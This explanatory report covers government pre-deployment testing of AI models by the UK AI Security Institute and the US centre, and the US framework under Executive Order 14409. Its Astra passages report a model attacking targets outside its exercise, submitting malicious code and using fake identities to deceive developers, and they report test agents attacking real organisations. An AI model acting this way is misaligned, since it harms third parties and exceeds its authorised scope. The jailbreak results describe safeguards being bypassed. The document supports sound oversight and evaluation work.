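# Government testing of AI models before release: what is tested, how hard the testers try, and who checks them

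## What is a government pre-deployment evaluation, and who carries it out?

A government pre-deployment evaluation is a test that a state body runs on an AI model before its developer releases it to the public. The developer gives the government team access to the model. The team sets it tasks, such as breaking into a simulated computer network or finding the fault in a laboratory procedure, then scores the results and reports them to the developer. The best-known testers are the UK's AI Security Institute and a centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. The UK institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists two evaluations they published jointly in November and December 2024, of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

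For example, the UK institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed this in a letter to a parliamentary committee. For one test, the institute's staff built simulations of very hard hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated every response from the outside world, so Astra could not reach any real system. In some runs, Astra went after targets outside the exercise. It wrote malicious code and submitted it to an open-source project, and it created fake identities to deceive the project's developers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, includes these findings and the institute's caveats.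 The biology results in the same document come from OpenAI's staff and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risk. The UK institute has itself set chemistry and biology questions for other models.

### Ability, protection and tendency

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when the testers make it try. One common format is the "capture the flag" challenge, in which the model has to find text hidden in a target computer system, so that a program can score success automatically. The UK institute grades its cyber tasks by the experience a person would need for them. Models completed under 9 per cent of its apprentice-level tasks in 2023 and around 50 per cent in 2025, according to a December 2025 press release from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Those figures are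 already out of date. By spring 2026, two models, the second of them OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had completed one of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks from start to finish in its tests.

Safeguard evaluations measure how well a model's protections stop people from using it for harm. Testers play the attacker and look for a jailbreak, a way of phrasing or structuring requests to get past the model's refusals. A "universal" jailbreak works across many harmful requests. The UK institute's staff needed minutes to find one in one model generation and several hours in the next, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology describes as a roughly 40-fold improvement. Several hours of expert work is still only a small obstacle to a determined group, though it is a real one to a casual user. The department also acknowledged that the testers had found some way around the protections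 of every system they tried.

The Astra simulations tested the model's tendency (researchers often say "propensity") to write malicious code unasked, rather than its ability to write it. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the testers rewrote the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, the count fell to 2 of 500. These results are harder to interpret than a capability score because Astra often wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings might be simulated. If the model attacks only targets it correctly believes are fake, the 60 runs are much weaker evidence of how it would behave on a real network. The institute said it could not yet tell how much this had affected the results and was running follow-up experiments.

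A model's result on one of the three measurements does not determine its results on the other two. A model may be highly capable and well protected, or weak and badly protected, and one that refuses every dangerous request from a user may still do something dangerous on its own during a long task. Readers of a headline saying that a government "tested" a model therefore can't tell which of the three it measured. The institute's contribution to Astra's system card covered the model's behaviour and how easily a monitor could follow its reasoning. OpenAI, SecureBio and a private security firm, Irregular, supplied the capability scores.

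### Getting a model to do its best

Safeguards make a model's ability harder to measure, because a refusal is scored the same as a wrong answer. For example, one of OpenAI's own biology tests of Astra has 60 multiple-choice questions on the kind of hands-on laboratory knowledge that textbooks leave out. OpenAI uses the experts' consensus score of 80 per cent as a warning line. Astra scored 63 per cent, or 90 per cent when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. The model would presumably have got some of the refused questions wrong, so its true level of knowledge lies somewhere between the two figures.

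Testers can avoid this guesswork by using a reduced-safeguard version, a copy of the model whose refusals or filters the developer has weakened or removed. Developers frequently give the US centre such copies, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. The British minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, said in August 2026 that the versions the UK institute had used in its recent cyber tests were not available to the general public, The Indian Express reported.

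Removing refusals is only part of what testers call elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an October 2024 essay, describes the main methods. Testers rewrite the instructions, adjust settings such as how varied the model's output may be, train the model further on similar tasks, and break through its safeguards where the developer has left them in place. They also build a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and memory and calls it repeatedly until the task ends. A language model can only return text on its own, but a scaffold lets it run a program, read the error message and try again.

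A good scaffold gives a model under test the tools a real attacker would have. The UK's AI Security Institute therefore gave its agents (models working through a scaffold) internet access, but in a small number of runs the agents used it against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed this in August 2026, paused its highest-risk cyber tests, and resumed most of its testing around the end of September after tightening access and adding live monitoring (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

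Testers also set a token budget, which limits how much text a model may read and write in one attempt at a task. Tokens are short chunks of text, often parts of words. A model that reaches the limit without solving the task may lack the ability, or it may have needed more tokens. In early 2026, the UK institute, working with Irregular, found that evaluators need large budgets to see what recent models can do in cyber tasks.

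Elicitation can also push a score too high. If testers refine their prompts and scaffold on the same tasks they later use for scoring, the score partly reflects that tuning rather than the model's ability, so the UK's AI Security Institute keeps the two sets of tasks apart. The larger worry is a score that is too low, because a model that fails a task may still be able to do it with better elicitation. In 2024 the institute wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a well-motivated attacker might. OpenAI likewise calls its Astra capability results a lower bound.

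### The two government bodies

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the UK's AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and describes itself as the first state-backed organisation of its kind. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said that the institute's scientists were "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination" and were concentrating on the most serious risks, including chemical and biological weapons and cyber-attacks. The department's press release of the same day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, also announced a team for criminal misuse and quoted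 Kyle's assurance that the institute's work would not change. Its later publications partly support that assurance. In the second half of 2025 it was still publishing studies of how chatbots persuade people and whether they misinform voters, which fit the word "safety" better than "security".

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST, part of the Department of Commerce. In 2024 NIST founded a consortium of companies, universities and other organisations alongside it, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI stayed within NIST and became the government's main point of contact for AI companies that want to arrange tests.

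The second change came from an executive order of late September 2026, in which President Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) by 12 October. The longer name does not by itself change what the centre tests, because the order for now defines the new term as the technologies that federal law already calls artificial intelligence, as TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'* points out.

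The US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, counting tests done both before and after release. Some of the models tested were still unreleased. The centre also has duties with no British counterpart. NIST's web page for the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists assessing foreign AI systems for hidden malicious behaviour and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments.

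Neither body is a regulator. Both obtain unreleased models through voluntary agreements with developers, and the UK institute cannot approve or ban a model. It wrote in 2024 that the science was too young for its tests to certify that a model is safe. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts ten other countries that have set up similar organisations, including France and Japan. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which met in Seoul in July 2026, works on common testing practices across countries.

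### Why governments test at all

When Sunak announced the institute, critics objected that it would duplicate work the companies were already doing, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*. The objection still has some force, because OpenAI tested Astra at length itself and brought in SecureBio, Irregular and Apollo Research, a private group that looks for deception in models. A government team therefore has to add something to the testing that companies already arrange.

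One reason for governments to test models is that they hold secret information about threats. If a model explains a step in making a pathogen, the danger depends on whether that step stops people in practice and on who is trying. The AI Security Institute argued in 2024 that detailed work on such questions often needs highly sensitive information about routes to harm and the people who might take them. A government can share this information with testers who have security clearance. The UK institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre and defence science agencies. In the US, experts from across government give feedback through a task force that the centre convenes, and the centre's agreements with developers allow testing in classified settings. However, the centre's own remit is to lead unclassified evaluations. This leaves an important part of the testing to other agencies, especially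 since Executive Order 14409 sets a classified threshold for cyber capabilities.

Outsiders can't easily judge how much the secret knowledge adds, because a government is least likely to publish the tests that depend on it most. The published description of the Astra simulations doesn't suggest that they needed secret knowledge. The institute based them on recent cases of models attacking real open-source projects.

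The other main answer is that a government earns no revenue from the launch, whereas a developer that finds a dangerous ability in its own model has a commercial reason to interpret the result generously. This is a good reason for outside testing, but governments have interests of their own. The press release that renamed the UK institute also announced an agreement with Anthropic meant to help the British economy grow, and the US centre's duties include securing American dominance of international standards. The testers also need the developer's cooperation to test its next model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the UK institute has no legal power to compel access and relies on the companies' goodwill, a weakness it shares with private evaluators.

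Governments also want early warning, so that the officials who defend public networks know before launch if a new model makes some kind of cyber-attack much easier. The UK government sends the institute's findings to its national security partners as well as to the developers, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). This seems the hardest reason for government testing to dismiss as duplicating companies' own tests, since a government can't use private results it never sees. There is some evidence that developers benefit too. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, although their source is the annual report of the institute's parent department.

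### What a result is worth

The value of a result depends on what the team tested, how hard it tried, and who can check its work. In the Astra evaluation, the institute covered what it called a small band of undesired behaviours, so a clean result would have left many others unexamined. It also had limited time to study how well monitors could follow the model's reasoning, and did not finish the part of that study in which the model works through a long task with tools. Results are even harder to check when testers use a version that the developer never releases, as they did in the UK cyber tests of summer 2026. Outside researchers then cannot repeat the test on the same model, and have to rely on what the institute and the company choose to publish.

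## How is a joint test of an unreleased model organised?

In a joint test, teams from two governments get access to the same unreleased model during the same period. Each team runs its own tasks on it, and the teams discuss their methods and findings before they publish. The UK and US institutes tested two models together in late 2024, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The technical reports on them describe the procedure from first access to final scores, though newer models have long overtaken both.

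### Agreements between governments and with developers

The two governments agreed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024. According to the UK government's summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluations, run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, look into exchanging staff, and share information across all their work. They would share only what national laws and their contracts allowed. This could seriously restrict a joint test of an unreleased model, since a contract with the developer may stop one institute from passing what it learns to the other. According to NIST, the institutes carried out the test on a public model in October and November 2024, when they and Singapore's institute tried out joint working on Llama 3.1 405B.

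Each institute relies on its own agreements with developers to test unreleased models. The UK institute had begun pre-deployment testing by February 2024, according to its dated list of posts. In August 2024 the US institute signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes them as a framework for access to major new models before and after release. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, noted that the memoranda were not legally binding.

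On 5 May 2026 NIST announced that the US centre, by then called CAISI, had made similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They cover testing before release, assessment after it and joint research, including in classified settings, and evaluators from other parts of government may take part. The government had renegotiated its older partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson said the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI are "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

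NIST did not say in its announcement how long before release a developer has to hand over a model, which models count, or what happens if the centre finds something alarming. It mentioned only "voluntary product improvements". NIST also did not say how thorough each of the centre's more than 40 completed evaluations was, so the total is hard to interpret. A two-day run of automated questions and a month of expert probing might each count as one evaluation.

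### The TRAINS Taskforce

The US institute brought in other agencies through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it set up on 20 November 2024. The Department of Energy (2024) listed experts from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. Defense One's *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security* (2024) also lists the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Ten national laboratories joined, according to one of them, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2024). MeriTalk reported that members lend specialists and technical infrastructure, develop new tests, and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises (tests in which staff play the attacker). NIST (2024) expected the membership to grow.

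In the o1 test, for example, specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read records of the model's attempts at hacking tasks and commented on how realistic the tasks were and what the model's strengths might mean for real attacks. Specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. The institutes published the cyber scores but not the specialists' opinions of them, which would have been at least as useful for judging the danger.

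### Choosing the model and the snapshot

In October 2024 the AI Security Institute wrote that it focused on models likely to match or beat the best existing ones. It judged this roughly by the amount of computation used in training, and acknowledged that this could miss other risky systems. Once the parties agree on a model, the developer supplies a snapshot, a copy frozen at one point in its development. The developer may keep changing the model until release, so the public may get a different version from the one tested.

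US AISI and UK AISI tested a snapshot of o1 that lacked some of the protections OpenAI planned for the released version. The snapshot also made mistakes when calling software tools and formatting its output, so the institutes adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors. In their technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), they warned that a version better at using tools might score higher, and they made no claims about other versions.

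It isn't entirely clear which Sonnet snapshot was tested. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) first give the model's release date as 22 October 2024. A page later they give 10 October as the release date of the version they tested, next to a product identifier ending in 20241022. One of the dates is probably a mistake. The institutes also describe the tested model as a pre-deployment version and warn that an updated one might give different results, so readers can't be sure that the tested and released versions were identical.

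The UK institute has considered doing most of its testing on a "proxy", an earlier model close enough to the final one for the results to apply to both. This would give testers more time, but it would make the snapshot problem worse unless someone can define "close enough", which the institute called an open scientific question.

### Access to more than the public product

In 2024 the UK institute asked developers for both the version of a model meant for release and a "helpful-only" version, which is not trained to refuse requests. It also wanted to switch safeguards on and off and to train the model further. It asked for regular technical discussions with the company's own testers, including about their internal results.

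Testers did not always get this much. The UK institute tested a near-final copy of the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and shared its results with the US institute. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Anthropic's account of this and infers that the access was as shallow as possible, because Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper. Anthropic's silence doesn't prove much. The post is more convincing when it argues more broadly that users with more time and later techniques may find abilities that testers with shallow access could not.

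Access seems to have improved since. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, published after the US institute became CAISI, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had given the UK institute non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Both government bodies were working with the two companies to find and fix weaknesses. NIST wrote in May 2026 that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced safeguards, so some tests may still be done without such models.

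Government testers also have secrets to protect, because a developer that records their questions could later train its model on them, and the test would lose its value. The UK institute therefore asks for guarantees that the developer will not log its tests. It also gives each company and each pre-deployment exercise a code name, and limits access to named staff. The institute acknowledged that this secrecy conflicts with the developer's needs, since a developer must know some detail about a test before it can trust the result or fix the fault.

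### Planning around a short deadline

Release dates put testers under pressure, so the UK institute writes most of the evaluation before the model arrives. Its staff choose the tasks, scoring rules and comparisons in advance, and draft the report and the kinds of headline claims it may contain. Research directors and outside advisers can then review all this without time pressure. Staff settle the final prompts and settings after the model arrives, because they need to try them on it.

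The institute also sorts its tests into tiers by effort. In its October 2024 plan, automated tests took a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If they found something worrying, staff would spend another one to two weeks on manual work, including new attacks on the safeguards. A large jump in ability would lead to several weeks of expert probing and perhaps experiments with human participants. A model that went through every stage would need more than a month, longer than the 30-day window in Executive Order 14409. The institute described the tiers as an ideal it had not yet reached.

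In both 2024 reports, the institutes said only that they had access for "a limited period" and did not give the number of days. In 2026, the UK institute still did not have enough time to finish part of its work on GPT-6 Astra before the system card came out.

### Dividing the work and running the tests

The 2024 tests were only loosely joint, because the US and UK institutes each ran their own tasks in parallel and kept their scores separate. In cyber security, for example, the US institute used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from hacking competitions, while the UK institute used 47 challenges, 32 of which it had developed privately. Public tasks are easier for outsiders to repeat, but the answers may have been in the model's training data. Using both kinds partly offsets the weaknesses of each.

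Staff first ran the model on a practice set of tasks and read the results for faults that might be limiting its performance. They corrected the prompts and the software, ran the full tests, and reviewed the scores. Some faults remained when they tested o1, so they returned to the practice set, made more corrections, and ran everything again.

For most cyber and software tasks, the model worked as an agent, through a scaffold. In the US cyber tests, an attempt failed if the model had not found the hidden text after 100 messages, each containing one action. Each model had ten attempts at every task, and the main score, "Pass@10", is the share of tasks it solved at least once. This score suits hacking because an attacker can usually tell whether an attempt has worked and try again if it hasn't.

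The institutes also ran the same tasks on earlier models, for comparison. In the test of the upgraded Sonnet, these reference models were its predecessor (the June version) and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. The o1 test added the upgraded Sonnet. The table gives the main scores, with the best reference model's score in brackets. The three cyber rows use Pass@10.

| Test | Institute | Upgraded Sonnet | o1 |
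|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench challenges | US | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| Cyber tasks, "technical non-expert" level | UK | 90% (82%) | 79% (90%) |
| Cyber tasks, "apprentice" level | UK | 36% (29%) | 36% or 46% (46%) |
| Improving machine-learning models | US | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

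The test of the upgraded Sonnet covered biology, cyber security, software and AI development, and safeguards. The cyber scores are less precise than they look because they come from so few tasks. Cybench has 40 challenges, so the difference between 32.5 and 35 per cent is a single challenge. The UK institute had only 14 tasks at apprentice level, which it defines as one to three years of professional experience, so the difference between 36 and 29 per cent is also one task. Sonnet was clearly not much better at hacking than its predecessor, but the test could not have detected a small improvement.

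The UK institute also helped the model with tasks it had failed, which showed how far it was from succeeding in a way that a success rate alone would not have shown. Staff gave hints or corrected it to see how much a human partner would have to contribute. In one task with three security flaws, Sonnet consistently found two, but could not exploit the flaw in the encryption even with extra hints. In another, staff gave it the right strategy and a skeleton of the code, and it still failed to write a working attack.

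The US institute tested Sonnet on biology using five sets of multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of practical research tasks. Sonnet did much worse than human experts on cloning, laboratory protocols and scientific figures, and about as well on tables. It slightly beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences when given a programming tool and biology software. The US institute did not ask directly about biological weapons. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* notes that the UK institute withheld its biology findings.

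The safeguards did badly in both institutes' tests. The US institute found that variants of public jailbreaks got the model to comply with most harmful requests in every category it tried. The UK institute reused an attack it had built for the previous Sonnet, without adapting it. On one public set of harmful requests, the new model complied 77.8 per cent of the time, and the attack worked on 97.8 per cent of the requests within five attempts. The model remained about as capable under the attack, with its accuracy on hard science questions going from 60.6 to 60.1 per cent. These are the exercise's most solid findings, since the effects are far too large to depend on one or two tasks.

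The institutes listed many limits of their tests. They tuned their software mainly for the two Sonnet models, which makes comparisons with OpenAI's models less fair. They also spent much less on each task than a human expert would cost, so a user with a bigger budget might get better results from the model. The UK institute did not test social engineering, the writing of malicious code, or knowledge of critical infrastructure, and none of its cyber tasks required the skills of a state-backed team.

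### OpenAI's o1

The o1 test covered the same areas except safeguards. Attacking the safeguards would have told the institutes little about the released model anyway, because the snapshot lacked some of its protections. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes o1 as roughly level with the reference models, except that it was better at cryptography challenges. On Cybench, o1 solved every task that any other model solved, and three more, all in cryptography. The US institute put the standard error on o1's 45 per cent at 8 points, so its lead over 35 per cent is at best weak evidence that it is better at hacking in general. o1 also kept solving tasks late in its allowance of 100 messages, after the other models had mostly levelled off, so a larger allowance might have raised its score.

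The snapshot's trouble with tools may explain some of the weaker results. In one UK exercise, the model had to give a correct answer even when the external tools it used were faulty. o1 succeeded in 24 per cent of attempts and o1-preview in 73 per cent. A newer model from the same company seems unlikely to have lost that much ability. The institutes did not say how much of the gap came from the snapshot, and outsiders cannot work it out from the published scores.

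In biology, o1 fell short of human experts on four of the five question sets and matched them on the fifth, which covered tables. On the 33 cloning questions, it reached the experts' level when the US institute gave it tools and took its most frequent answer over 20 tries. The institute also rewrote some of the sequence questions so that the model had to produce an answer instead of picking one, and scores generally fell. Many of the wrong answers were off by one, such as 380 instead of 379.

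The report contains an error that affects a headline result. o1's score at apprentice level is 46 per cent in the summary of the cyber section, equal to the upgraded Sonnet's, but 36 per cent in the detailed results and in NIST's summary. According to the detailed results, there were 13 tasks. If each task counts as either solved or unsolved, no number of solved tasks gives 36 per cent, whereas six gives 46. The higher figure may therefore be correct, in which case NIST's summary wrongly shows o1 behind the upgraded Sonnet.

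Scores are also hard to compare between reports. The upgraded Sonnet appears in both, and between November and December its apprentice-level cyber score rose from 36 to 46 per cent while its score for improving machine-learning models fell from 57 to 49. For the machine-learning test, the US institute had raised the message limit from 60 to 100 and the number of attempts from five to ten, and the later results table lists eight tasks instead of nine. Comparisons within one report are safer because the models faced much the same conditions.

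The UK institute wrote that it could not assess the upper limit of o1's cyber abilities in the time it had. It had tried only one type of agent software and had not specialised it for o1. The error bars in the report show only how scores might vary with a different sample of tasks, so they do not reflect these limits on the testing.

### Returning the findings and publishing them

The institutes gave Anthropic and OpenAI their initial findings before each model's release. They did not publish the companies' replies or say whether either company changed anything as a result. Both reports carry a warning not to read the results as a sign that a model is safe or appropriate for release. In 2024 the UK institute was still working out how to tell a developer about findings that touch on national security.

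The public got the results later, after each model had been released. Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet on 22 October 2024, and the institutes published their report four weeks later, on 19 November. For o1 the gap was 13 days. Both reports left out the UK biology results, and the UK institute did not describe the jailbreaks it used on Sonnet, giving them only labels such as "Known Attack #1". Withholding those details is sensible, since the attacks worked, but other researchers cannot repeat the tests without them.

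Developers can also publish government findings in their own system cards. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) mentions the two institutes' tests in one sentence and says that they are not included. Readers lost little, because the institutes published their own report within two weeks. OpenAI included far more of the UK institute's findings in Astra's system card in September 2026, including the run counts and caveats.

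## Who decides whether governments get access, and what can they do with the result?

In Britain and the United States, a government team can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. In the European Union, the Commission can demand access by law, but its powers cover models on the EU market, so they usually apply after release. The table compares the arrangements as of early November 2026.

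| Question | US framework (Executive Order 14409) | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is access voluntary? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who sets the threshold for testing? | The director of the National Security Agency, in secret | The institute, which chooses the models it asks for | EU law, which includes a public computing threshold |
| Who sees the result? | Federal agencies, plus developers and researchers "as appropriate" | The developer, British security bodies, and the public if someone publishes it | The Commission, under a duty of confidentiality |
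| Can the government stop a release? | Not under the order | No | Not in advance, but the Commission can act against a model on the market |

The US centre's separate agreements with developers, including those of May 2026, are also voluntary.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. Most of it is about defending government networks and critical infrastructure against hacking. Officials had been alarmed by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit software flaws far faster than people can, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). Section 3 of the final order is much weaker than earlier drafts. An early unsigned draft would have made government review mandatory,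 and a later one allowed 90 days for it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

Clause (a) gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process, a secret set of tests for measuring how good a model is at hacking. A model that scores above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA, an intelligence agency within the Department of Defense, has the deciding role. Its director sets the threshold after consulting other officials and, according to Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), also designates the models. NIST is only one of the bodies the three agencies must consult.

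The threshold is based only on cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very helpful to someone making a pathogen would fall outside Section 3.

The government has good reason to keep the benchmark secret, because adversaries who saw it could work out which attacks the government can detect, as Hickok (2026) acknowledges in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*. But secrecy also prevents smaller companies and academic researchers from knowing where the threshold is or whether the NSA applies it consistently. Agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company may learn its own model's score without any results becoming public.

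Clause (b) told the agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives critical infrastructure companies as an example of such partners. They could use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before attackers get it.

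The 30-day period ends when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, which may be well before the public launch. News reports often describe it instead as a period before public release. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that gave the agencies three days would still comply with the clause. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* points out that the order has no criteria for choosing the partners. Being chosen is commercially valuable because it gives a company early access to the strongest model.

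Under clause (c), Section 3 cannot be read as authorizing any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Section 3 also contains no procedure for a model whose test results are alarming. The agencies can warn the developer and start repairing their own systems, but the order gives them no way to delay the launch. Developers also have little legal protection, because a standard provision at the end of the order prevents anyone from enforcing it in court. A company could not rely on the order to hold the agencies to the 30-day limit or to their duty of confidentiality.

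### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework by the deadline of 1 August 2026. Two days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), so secrecy about the framework is harder to justify than secrecy about the benchmark.

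OpenAI, Anthropic and Google knew more about the framework than the public did because they had reviewed a draft and sent the White House joint comments, according to a Politico report cited in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). They asked the government not to interfere with A/B tests, which compare versions of a product, during development, and the White House agreed. The framework reportedly covers only proprietary models. If so, it excludes models that anyone can download, which no one can recall after release.

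On 10 September the framework was still unpublished. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or say whether one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra and called the process "productive". In August, DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, reported that the NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part. The access the NSA wants, according to that headline, goes well beyond the order, which provides for access only to models above the threshold.

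A nonprofit, Protect Democracy Project, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four government bodies on 1 September. In its complaint, it called the arrangement a "secret de facto regulatory regime" (Berg, 2026, *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*). A White House spokesperson replied that even unclassified material was not something "we are going to broadcast" to everyone (TechRadar, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*).

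The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office handling the request, declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a letter of 30 October, it withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny, a small news site, describes the list of documents that came with the letter in *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July, and the government is withholding it partly on national security grounds. This seems inconsistent with the spokesperson's comment about unclassified material. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons as of 6 November.

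The list includes 28 messages to AI companies, dated between 25 June and 17 September, naming the trusted partners that the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. Officials were therefore clearing partners about five weeks before they finished the framework. The messages show that the government was helping to decide who got new models early, but not what the tests found or whether any developer changed its plans.

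Hickok notes that the order does not require even an unclassified summary for Congress. The US centre has also stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, so outsiders have lost a source of information.

### Other forms of pressure on US developers

The administration has also restricted releases by means other than the order. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, wrote in July 2026 that the government had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Earlier in the year the government stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. These may be two accounts of the same episode. In July the White House demanded that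 OpenAI release a new model first to organisations the government had approved, according to *Politico*, an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant that summarises American reporting.

These cases make it less reassuring for a developer that reviews are voluntary. A company may legally decline one, but it has to consider what else the government might do. The Department of Defense had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using Anthropic's technology, and the company sued to overturn the label. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government could use its say over trusted partners against companies it is in conflict with, Tom's Hardware reported.

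Public evidence shows the government approving early customers and, outside the order, restricting particular models. It doesn't show that a company needs approval for an ordinary launch under the framework, and nobody outside can check because the government won't release the seven pages. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) goes further than this evidence supports, claiming that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products.

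### Testing without legal power in the United Kingdom

The UK institute has no statutory powers, so developers can legally refuse to give it access to a model. If it finds something dangerous, it also can't order the developer to delay or fix the model.

The institute's influence comes from being useful to developers and trusted by them. Its director, Henry de Zoete, made this argument in the letter confirming the Astra test. He wrote that "trusted relationships" allowed the institute to test models representing large jumps in capability, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. The same letter showed the weakness of relying on trust, because the institute had not received Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, which the company said was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations".

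A developer can also stop outside testing for its own reasons, as Anthropic did when it halted external cyber evaluations in July 2026. Neither the UK institute nor the US centre could have forced a test to go ahead.

### The White House request to test first

In late September 2026, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to the UK institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. The request was about which government would test the models first, although headlines such as *White House tells AI giants to hold models back* (Koopman, 2026) made it sound like a ban. A senior American official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partner countries, and called this "our policy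 with every new frontier model".

The UK institute can still test a model before release if the US government tests it first. OpenAI submitted Astra to the US government, and the institute still tested it before release. But if the American agencies use their full 30 days and the developer then wants to launch quickly, the institute may have only a few days left, and it was already short of time on Astra.

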